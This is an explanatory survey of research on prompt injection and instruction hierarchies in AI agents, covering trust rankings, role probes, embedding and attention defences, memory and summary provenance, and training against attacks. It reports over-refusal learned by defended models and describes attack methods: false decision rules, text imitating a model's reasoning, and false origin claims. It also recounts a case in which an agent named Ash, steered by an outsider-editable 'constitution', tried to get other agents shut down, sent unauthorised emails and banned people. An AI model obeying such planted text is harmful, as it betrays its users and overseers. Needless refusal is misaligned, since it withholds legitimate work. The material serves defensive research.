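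A different problem arises when several principals have the same rank. The rule that later instructions replace earlier ones makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but if a buyer and a seller are both users of the same agent, it lets whoever writes last override the other. The formal procedure also depends on order. Suppose one colleague asks for a meeting on Monday, another wants it later in the week, and a third can attend only on Thursday. An agent that starts with the Monday request must drop the other two, while one that starts with either of the others can satisfy two people. The ranking doesn't favor any order, so the builder has to add a rule, such as giving each person authority over separate matters or referring conflicts to somebody senior to all of them.

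### Stating the ranking in the prompt

The easiest way to give a model such a ranking is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input. Zhang and colleagues call this trust-hierarchy prompting and tested two versions. The generic version ranks system configuration above user instructions and user instructions above tool outputs, and adds that not everything a tool returns has equal authority. The specific version describes the agent's job and names the authoritative sources for that job. For marketplace disputes, it ranks platform policies and verified data above claims by buyers and sellers, and explains that both parties have money at stake.

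The benchmark contains 90 cases in three simulated workplaces: a company office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case, a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, has planted text that would corrupt the agent's current task. The user's request always makes clear what should determine the outcome. Five models from 2025 and early 2026 each faced 1,433 attacks.

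| System prompt | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ranking | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Generic ranking | 12.8% | 99.6% | 88.2% |
| Ranking that names the authoritative sources | 8.9% | 99.3% | 91.6% |

The generic ranking prevented about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the specific one prevented nearly half. Neither reduced useful work. Models completed more tasks when not under attack, although more than half of that gain came from Kimi K2.5, which had completed only 87.8% of its tasks without a ranking. The benefit also varied by model. With the specific ranking, attack success fell from 11.1% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23.2% to 17.1% for DeepSeek V3.1.

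Zhang and colleagues warn that these figures may overstate the benefit elsewhere, because they constructed the cases from the same principles that the prompts state. A real shop will have conflicts that its developer didn't foresee when writing the list. The specific version also adds a description of the agent's role as well as the names of the sources, so the names alone may not explain the difference between the two versions. A simpler measure, repeating the user's request after every tool result, reduced attack success to 10.4%, lower than the rate with the generic ranking. A ranking may therefore work partly by reminding the model of its task.

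When the prompt had no ranking, false rules were the most effective single-reason attack. Planted text that asserted a false decision rule succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 15.0% for text that only stated the outcome the attacker wanted. Resampling the cases gave a range of 2.0 to 10.4 percentage points for this gap. False claims about which actions were available or about the current situation also did better than stated outcomes on average, but by margins that chance could explain. The specific ranking reduced the success rate of false rules to 10.9%.

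About one attack in eleven still succeeded with the better prompt. A written ranking helps only if the model can tell which source each piece of text came from and has learned to treat the sources differently, and models are unreliable at both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system could also check the agent's actions and accept each important value only from a source entitled to set it. In the shop, the payment software could take the refund amount from the order record and refuse anything above 200 pounds without a colleague's approval, even if the agent had been misled.

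## Keeping track of where a text came from

A ranking of sources can't help a model that mistakes one source for another, and obeying the ranking more strictly only makes the model act on that mistake more consistently. Suppose the shop's agent follows its ranking perfectly but takes the customer's attached "policy update" for a message from the developer. It will treat the update as a newer rule from the developer, drop the 200-pound limit and pay the 240 pounds at once.

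When an agent acts on a command planted in a web page, it may have registered that the command came from the page and obeyed anyway, or it may have attributed the command to the user. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which happened. Training on conflicts between sources might correct an agent that identifies the source but still obeys, but it will do much less for one that misidentifies the source.

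### Measuring which role a model perceives

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied role confusion, in which a model represents text as belonging to a role the text doesn't have, so that it gains that role's authority. They measured this with role probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes for each token to estimate which role the model assigns to it.

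Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe. User messages have user tags and also sound like requests, so nobody could say which of the two the probe had learned to detect. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model and put every passage into five roles: system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the model's own reasoning. (Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has a role of its own because the model is supposed to act on its conclusions.) The wording was identical in all five roles, so only the tags could account for any difference in the model's internal numbers. For each token t, the probe converts those numbers, written hₜ, into a probability for each role:

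Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

The same calculation gives a score for each of the other roles. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They kept the words the same and changed only the tags:

| Tags around the conversation | Probability of "reasoning" for the model's reasoning text |
| --- | --- |
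| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

In the last case, the probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being user text, although all of it was inside user tags. The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it responded to text that sounded like reasoning. This suggests that the model represents a reasoning tag and a reasoning style in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

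One conversation about tomatoes isn't much evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models. They put users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. The probes still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text.

The researchers also tested whether this confusion affects behaviour. They sent six OpenAI models harmful requests with deceptive text that imitated the models' reasoning and justified compliance. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rewrote the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10% overall, with a sharp drop for every model. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which makes sense if the models mistook the text for conclusions they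 had already reached and so had no reason to check it.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues planted a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command the same but presented it in 212 ways, and sampled 1,000 attempts. Before the agent had written anything, they measured the Userness of the command, leaving out the surrounding words. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The presentations that produced the highest Userness all claimed that the command came from the user. An untrusted page could therefore change the apparent origin of its text by including a false statement about where the text came from.

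Some of that rise may have other causes, since a presentation that raises Userness may also be more persuasive in its own right. But Userness still predicted success among presentations that claimed the same origin, so role confusion probably explains at least part of the rise. The evidence that models have no reliable record of the true tags is weaker. The probe finds one signal in which tag and style overlap, and the model could represent the tags more clearly elsewhere. In another of the paper's tests, five of the six models obeyed ordinary planted commands at most 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues think the models resist these commands because they have memorised familiar attacks, and point to people who keep adapting their attacks until they succeed. The probes don't test that explanation directly, and the researchers applied them only to open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

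The probes also showed that the further into the input a token is, the less the model represents it as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This may be why models neglect the later parts of long system prompts. A shop that puts its refund limit at the end of a very long list of rules may be putting it where the model is least likely to recognize it as a system instruction.

### Marking text inside the model's input

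The simplest remedy is to mark untrusted text more clearly. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one delimiter (a fixed marker) precedes the trusted instruction and another precedes the outside data. A related technique, spotlighting, changes the untrusted text itself so that the mark runs all the way through it. Both are simple to apply and work with any model. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that delimiters, role labels and written warnings don't create a hard security boundary. The model may ignore the mark, and an attacker may imitate it unless the application removes imitations. A stricter method called StruQ trains a model to follow only what arrives in an instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires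 retraining the model and changing its interface, which a company that rents a closed model can't do.

How much a visible label helps depends heavily on the model. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) simulated an office assistant that saves notes from documents and uses them weeks later to pay suppliers or send reports. Some documents contained planted instructions or false account details. Motwani compared notes without labels, notes with a "trusted" or "untrusted" label that the model could see, and notes with the same labels, which software outside the model also enforced. The table shows how often planted items later caused a wrong action.

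| Model | No labels | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The labels failed when the model had only an untrusted note. Llama then used the note for a payment or a report in 347 of 349 cases, and Terra did so in 145 of 214. These results are more encouraging than those of Ye and colleagues, but Motwani's planted texts were fixed, simple and not adapted to defeat the labels.

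Developers can also put untrusted text in a tool message, because the tool role has no authority in rankings like OpenAI's. This needs no new technology, but it may achieve little if the model still treats user-style text inside tool tags as user text. Researchers who tried it with seven models that graded other models' answers found no reliable benefit, and when the task was to mark school mathematics, it usually made attacks more successful. One possible reason is that most tool results a model sees in training are search results or program outputs that it is right to believe. If so, the tool role signals both that the model shouldn't obey the text and that it should trust it. That may be acceptable for a command in a web page, but a forged announcement that the shop has lifted its limit can do harm if the model merely believes it.

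A more thorough change is to give each role its own embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model converts a token into before it computes anything else. In most models, the word "refund" gets the same embedding in a developer's message as in a customer's attachment. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) concludes from this that no such model can prevent prompt injection perfectly unless something else enforces a separation. The result doesn't quantify how rare successful attacks can become, and it doesn't rule out other designs. One of these, Instructional Segment Embedding, adds a learned set of numbers for the role to each token's embedding. Another, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of data by a fixed amount. Both designs mark every token's role in a way that an attacker can't reproduce by typing.

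The weakness so far is that the model becomes less capable. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*, the model completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. Its score on a test of general knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt, fell from 68% to 52%. The researchers suspect the cause is retraining the whole model on a narrow set of short exchanges, so a better training set might solve the problem without changing the embeddings.

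Shilov and colleagues propose a smaller intervention. A model has many attention heads, each of which determines how much earlier tokens influence the current one. Their method gives each head a set of gates, one for each combination of trusted and untrusted text:

new attention weight ∝ exp(original score) × gate, where the gate is between 0 and 1

If a head scores a user's instruction and an injected one equally, but its gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.01 for untrusted text, the user's instruction receives 99% of the attention the two share. A head that extracts facts from documents can keep its gates open. The method trains only 18,432 numbers for gpt-oss-20b, and the model's score on the knowledge test fell by one point.

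The researchers then trained another model to write injections tailored to each defence. The best of these attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version fine-tuned to ignore injections, and 10% against the version with gates. Attackers with full access to the model and enough computing power could still get through, but they needed roughly three times as much computing power to succeed half the time. As with changes to embeddings, only someone who controls the model's weights can use gates. Gates also depend on the application to sort text correctly into trusted and untrusted. If the shop's developer delegates authority to a file of refund terms, the application has to mark that file as trusted, or the gates will suppress it too.

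### How summaries and memories lose the source

Even a model that identifies every role correctly can later lose track of where a text came from, because agents rewrite what they have read. When a long task fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the surrounding software requests a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined the compaction code of nine coding agents. Five of them first turn the conversation into a single block of plain text in which ordinary words mark who wrote each message. Outside text can imitate those words, and when Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval this way, it appeared in the summary as the user's own statement 87–100% of the time. This never happened in the four agents that keep each message's role in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, which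 sells security products, and most of the tests used artificial conversations, but the contrast is very large and has a clear cause. Once the software has merged the roles into the text, even an accurate summary will repeat the false attribution. A rule in the prompt against following injected instructions stopped only 13–25% of these cases. Comparing the summary with the user's stored messages caught 77% and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

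Keeping the roles separate doesn't settle what role the summary itself should have. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted the summary as a user message every time. Codex is one of the four agents that kept roles separate in Dabirsiaghi's tests, but even when its summary correctly attributes a claim to a document, the model still receives the whole summary as a user message.

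Keeping track of where a text came from matters most for software that reads the user's latest request to decide what an agent may do. In one test by Fei and colleagues, a user said whom to pay, an attacker's notice stated a different payment account as fact, and the user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When the software wrote permissions from a summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one permission-writing model and 59% with another. The permissions never allowed that payment when the software used the user's own words.

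Fei and colleagues also prove that better reading can't solve this. Suppose a system decides from text alone, with no separate record of who wrote what. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases. It is 0 if legitimate and forged records look exactly alike, and 1 if they never look alike. If the distance for the shop's policy updates is 0.3, an agent that accepts 90% of genuine updates must accept at least 60% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, it must accept 90% of them too. Injected commands are easier to catch than a false account number in a notice, because real invoices and notices rarely contain commands for an AI model, while a false account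 number looks like any other.

Long-term memory loses sources in a similar way. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, it came only from a source that couldn't authorise a later action based on it, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 saved at least some unauthorised statements with more authority than their source allowed. The other avoided the error by saving none of those statements. On average, the systems gave 18% of the unauthorised statements too much authority, kept 8% with proper limits and left out 74%, so a low error rate often results from leaving statements out.

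Zhan and colleagues then gave models such memories and a task that depended on them. Without any record of the source, the models took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted one 49.4% of the time, so they weren't distinguishing between the two. Naming the source within the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label for the memory's authority reduced them to 5.8%, and permitted actions rose slightly. The label probably works better because it specifies what the memory may be used for, while the model has to infer this from a phrase such as "according to a report".

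*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory with the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it, its confidence and any later updates. For the shop's gift-card note, the link to the original text would be the most valuable part of the record, because the agent could use it to recover a condition left out of a summary.

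Merging notes also needs care. In Motwani's simulation, visible labels alone caused trouble because the software combined notes on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level of any of them. A user's own answer could become untrusted after being merged with a supplier's email. The three models that followed the labels most closely then asked the user again, and nearly half of their questions were about details the user had already supplied. Good source records also make repairs possible. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end, 67–93% of the planted notes remained in memories that lacked source records, and none remained in memories that had them.

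### Checking the source with software outside the model

Since every mark inside the input depends on the model to respect it, some designers keep the decisive record elsewhere. Fei and colleagues built a gate that gives the permission software only what the user really wrote. It works in three steps:

1. When a user's message arrives, trusted software attaches a cryptographic tag that nobody can produce without a secret key.
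2. At each compaction, the software copies the user's messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission software does not.
3. Before anyone derives new permissions, the gate checks every tag, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the agent may do nothing.

The tags stop an attacker from inventing a user message, the signed order stops them from replaying an old request, and the count stops them from leaving out a later cancellation. In 40 attacked tasks, none of the actions the attacker wanted went through, and the gate also withstood eight attacks designed specifically against it.

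An attacker who tampers with the records can still stop the agent from working. The gate also treats anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so if a customer pastes in a forged policy update, the gate attributes it to the customer. This is harmless for the shop, since a customer has no authority over the refund limit. It is more dangerous for someone whose assistant can access their bank account. When the user leaves a detail to a document, for instance by asking the agent to pay whatever account an invoice names, the gate can't distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one unless the software also authenticates the supplier.

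The shop could use the same idea for its policies by signing each genuine amendment and accepting only signed ones. The customer's attachment would fail this check however convincing it looked. But a signature only proves where a message came from, so a message containing a developer's typing error could also have a valid signature.

Enforcement reduces how much the assistant can do on its own, even when nobody attacks. In Motwani's simulation, the software didn't let an untrusted note trigger a payment until the user had confirmed it. The share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100% with no defence. The user had to confirm each legitimate fact from outside once, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. The few attacks that succeeded against Llama did so because the simulated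 user, who approved one bad request in ten, approved them. When the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, Llama's failure rate rose from 5% to 15%. Real people may do worse, because they get used to clicking "approve".

For a business that rents its model, this is still probably the best place to begin. The business can't change the embeddings or add gates, and a model update may change without warning how well labels work. The rule that the software won't make a payment based on an unconfirmed document stays the same whichever model the business uses.

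### The constitution that an outsider could edit

A stored link can be more dangerous than a stored note, because the linked text can change after the agent has accepted it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in AI agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another participant, Negev, had no authority over Ash but suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for managing the Discord server.

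The document was on GitHub Gist, a website for sharing text files, where Negev could edit it at any time. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file and so returned to it in later sessions. Negev then added special days with their own rules of conduct, along with a list of people to ban from the server. Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, sent emails without permission and removed several people from the server, including researchers. It also shared the constitution with other agents without prompting.

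Ash at first refused about half the time when Negev asked it to follow the rules for a special day. Negev then reworded the rules, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, and eventually Ash complied in every case. Ash was evidently judging the rules by how they sounded, so Negev could keep rewording them until they sounded acceptable. Checking who had written the rules would have given the same answer each time, regardless of the wording.

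A simple note of origin might not have been enough. "Ash helped to write this constitution" was true and would have made the document seem trustworthy, but it did not cover what Negev added later. A better record would have named Negev as the person who proposed the document and could still edit it, and shown that Chris had never approved it as a source of rules. It would also have identified the exact version Ash had accepted, for example by a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. Software could then have treated every edit as a new proposal and asked Chris before Ash acted on it. When Ash passed the link to other agents, the record would have had to go with it. Otherwise, they would have seen a fellow agent's recommendation and no sign of Negev.

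The record would also have to be somewhere Ash couldn't change it. The agents in this study could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, is not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow it. They wanted to find out what could go wrong, and we can't estimate how often it would from a single agent on one server. But any agent that takes its rules from a shared document has the same weakness, because everyone who can edit the document has some control over what the agent does.

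### Where the likeness to human source confusion ends

People often use a memory's features, such as how vivid it is, to infer where it came from. The models that Ye and colleagues probed judged text by its style in a similar way. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) compared people and models more directly, using a task from psychology. Six open-weight models were given word pairs to read or complete. The researchers supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. The models then had to say where each second word had come from.

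When the question came straight after the word, every model correctly identified all its own words. When it came after a series of pairs, the models correctly identified 66% of the supplied words but only 48% of their own. Without feedback, the figures were 76% and 38%. People doing similar tasks also tend to attribute their own ideas to an outside source, but they usually perform well above chance, whereas most of these models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart. The models were fairly old versions of Gemma and Llama. The researchers also left the maximum conversation length at the software's default, which may have cut off the beginning of some longer runs.

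Unlike a model, someone who can't remember whether they read a story or dreamt it has no label to look up. When gpt-oss-20b represented user text as its own reasoning, the correct tags were still in its input, so its error was one of perception. A model's situation resembles human forgetting only when a careless summary has removed the label. Models are also easier to deceive about a source because they use a text's style to identify it, and an attacker chooses every word of that text. A liar can't easily make you remember the sound of a conversation that never took place.

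Related words can make people remember words they never heard, but in the simplest version of Ranjan and colleagues' task, related pairs made the models slightly more accurate at copying the word they had been given. Telling the models after each answer whether it was right didn't reliably help. Llama 3.3 became better at identifying sources in the shorter series, but its confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy. The smallest Gemma model began to systematically reverse its answers, calling its own words the user's and the user's words its own.

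## Training models to follow the ranking

A model can read every role label correctly and still obey the wrong message if it has not learned to act on the labels. Stating the ranking in the prompt stops only some attacks, so developers also train the model on many examples in which it scores higher for following the more senior source.

### The first instruction hierarchy

OpenAI developed the method on a much older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time gave every message the same privileges, like a computer that runs every program with full administrative rights. They wanted models to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer has set up a car salesman bot, the model should follow a user's request to use Spanish but not an order to sell a car for one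 dollar.

They used language models to write training examples of both sorts:

- For instructions that fit, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into pieces and spread the pieces over messages of different rank. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
- For instructions that don't fit, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise continue.

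Training on these examples raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, compared with a version of the model trained without them. The gain was up to 34% on types of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of training, such as attempts to extract a password. Training also worked far better than explaining the hierarchy in a system message. However, the trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected more data to solve this.

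They also simplified by treating any instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. In the shop, a model that learned this thoroughly would ignore a file of refund terms that the developer had told it to follow. Answering as if a message didn't exist also discards any useful information in it, such as a customer's correction of the delivery date.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

OpenAI's more recent method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the task is hard rather than because it has misjudged the ranking. The grader may be another language model that makes mistakes. Or the model may find a way to score well without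 learning the ranking.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, designed a training set to avoid all three. The rules in it are trivial to follow, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. A few lines of code can check each one. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a senior message that states the rule, a blank space for a junior message, and the checking code.
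2. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a junior message meant to make the model break the rule. It tries the message on the current version of the model, sees the result and revises, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. The attacker's final message fills the blank. The model answers several times, and the code scores each answer.
4. Training adjusts the model towards the answers that kept the rule.

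The attacker never learns, but its messages become harder to resist because it keeps testing them on an improving opponent. The code checks only the senior rule. This is enough because, under the ranking procedure described earlier, a junior instruction counts only if it is compatible with the senior ones.

The researchers mixed in ordinary work, such as writing and using tools, so that the model wouldn't lose other skills. They also included tasks in which refusing counts as failure. In one, the senior message includes a password labeled as not confidential, and the attacker rewords a harmless request for it until the request looks forbidden.

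Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to human attackers who could keep revising | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers that beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
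| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers, who usually competed for shares of a $510 bounty on each combination of model and task type. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, so the improvement didn't come from attackers giving up sooner. The losses in chat quality and preference are small but affect every conversation, most of which involve no attack.

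The researchers then reversed the reward and trained an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually during training. The 94.1% figure therefore applies only to the attacks in those tests, and a determined opponent with enough computing power could succeed more often than those attacks did.

### Over-refusal as a learned shortcut

Suppose a model trains on many tasks in which a user asks for a password. It could learn to check each request against the developer's rule, or to refuse whenever a password comes up. If 2% of the requests are legitimate, always refusing is correct on 98% of the tasks, which beats a model that checks the rule and judges 95% of them correctly. If 20% are legitimate, always refusing is correct on only 80%, and checking the rule does better.

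Over-refusal often results from this kind of shortcut. The model has learned some feature that accompanied attacks in training, and it reacts to that feature whether or not there is a conflict. The best evidence for this comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained another version without the tasks that punish needless refusal.

| Average score (higher is better) | With those tasks | Without them |
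| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 0.950 | 0.831 |
| Safety | 0.957 | 0.974 |
| Helpfulness | 0.773 | 0.613 |

The version without them did better on robustness and safety, so a developer who measured only those two would have released the model that turns away honest customers more often.

The remedy also helped mainly with harmless requests resembling those in training, where GPT-5-Mini-R's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00. On harmless requests adapted from Tensor Trust, an online game about stealing passwords, the score went from 0.91 to 0.90. The extra tasks seem to have stopped over-refusal from getting worse on the Tensor Trust requests, without making the model better at recognising harmless requests in general.

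Anthropic has run into the same problem. It reports that on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate ones more often.

### Surface cues in trained defences

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in two older open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral. They compared the ordinary models with versions fine-tuned using StruQ, the instruction-channel method mentioned earlier, or SecAlign. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over answers that follow a planted one. All the test prompts were harmless.

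One experiment put two unrelated questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each.

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
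| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the models apparently learned to reject anything that comes late. A customer support model trained this way might answer a customer's question about a refund, then refuse a harmless question about a kettle because it came later.

Li and colleagues report that a single word typical of attacks, such as "override", can raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but in their data the words themselves explain only about 11 points. The 50-point figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before a model sees them. It flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of harmless prompts containing such words. When the researchers removed the words from the second set, the filter still flagged 47.7%. The fine-tuned models were less affected.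 On the prompts with suspicious words, Llama 3 refused 7% without a defence, 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign, while Mistral with SecAlign refused none.

The defended models also scored lower on three academic tests. The researchers attribute the lower scores to unfamiliar topics, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and the fine-tuning may instead have made the models less capable.

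These defences learn from fixed sets of examples, whereas GPT-5-Mini-R was trained against attacks that kept changing, so it may not have learned the same shortcuts. There is some evidence that it learned more than a few cues. Its training tasks concerned words, formats and secrets, yet its robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI test of commands planted in tool output. On a public test that includes such commands, its robustness rose only from 88% to 91%.

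The results are less encouraging for conflicts between different ranks. GPT-5-Mini-R improved by 11 or 12 points when a user contradicted a system or developer message in one of OpenAI's multi-turn tests, but it stayed at 86% when a developer contradicted the system message. A model that had learned the ranking as a general rule should have improved on both. It may instead have become more likely to resist users' instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that no published method had tested every pair of levels or trained models on more than three or four. It proposes training on five levels, with greater weight on more serious violations.

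### Where reasoning models lose the ranking

When a model breaks the ranking, its answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide following the ranking into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which prevails, and writing an answer that complies. They tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all write out their reasoning. Whenever a model broke the ranking, an evaluator model read the reasoning and identified the earliest step that had failed.

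Each conversation began with a system rule and ended with a conflicting user request. The researchers inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. At each length, they used 541 conflicts about things like format and word count, and 1,860 in which the user tried to obtain protected text or get around an access rule.

Models generally failed more often in longer conversations, for reasons that varied by model and task. When the instructions conflicted over format, Qwen mostly found both and chose the wrong one in short conversations, but increasingly overlooked the system rule in longer ones. When they conflicted over protected text, Qwen again mostly chose the wrong instruction, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose the right one but then failed to follow it. In one such failure, a model wrote that its answer must not contain a secret code, then revealed the code while restating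 its instructions in another form.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, but the distinction helps in deciding what to train. Training on more examples of higher-ranked rules overriding lower-ranked ones should help a model that chooses the wrong instruction. It may do little for a model that has forgotten a rule given twenty messages earlier, or for one that decides correctly and then writes something else.

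Models can also fail to use knowledge that they evidently have. In a smaller experiment, the system message told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the instruction from the request, but never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was almost always right, even in the longest conversations.

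This suggests asking the model every time. Kariyappa and Suh tried two versions, both using the model as its own monitor. One checks the input for conflicts while the model is answering, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds any. The other reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. The better of the two reduced failures on format rules by 81–99% across Gemma, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On requests without a conflict, the input check increased the typical response time by 17%, and the review by 48%.

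Attackers who could revise their messages were harder to stop. The input check reduced their success against GPT-5.3 by 45%. In nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the conflict, but the model complied with the attack even after the warning. This is a reason for the shop to have the payment software act on the monitor's alarm, instead of only passing the warning back to the agent.

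Such checks can still help after training. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini-R review its own answers and block violations, human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. Other additions, such as repeating the senior instruction at the end, had helped the untrained model but added little robustness to the trained one, with a larger loss of capability.

### What security costs in fidelity

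A model can avoid obeying a planted command by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. Most tests of attacks count both as success, although someone who wants a document translated needs all of it. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, wrote 1,168 examples in which the two produce different results. In one, a user wants a list of all universities in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California". A model that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The other tasks involved counting, translating and editing.

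The researchers tested 48 combinations of models, reasoning settings and defences. They defined security as the share of cases in which the model did not answer the planted question, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore the planted question. No combination did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. High reasoning effort improved security by an average of 12.6 points and left fidelity almost unchanged.

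Results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B show that the defences differed in what happened to the planted text. ASIDE and Instructional Segment Embedding mark roles in the embeddings. DefensiveTokens is another published defence.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed the text | Ignored it | Processed it as content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Instructional Segment Embedding | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
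| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

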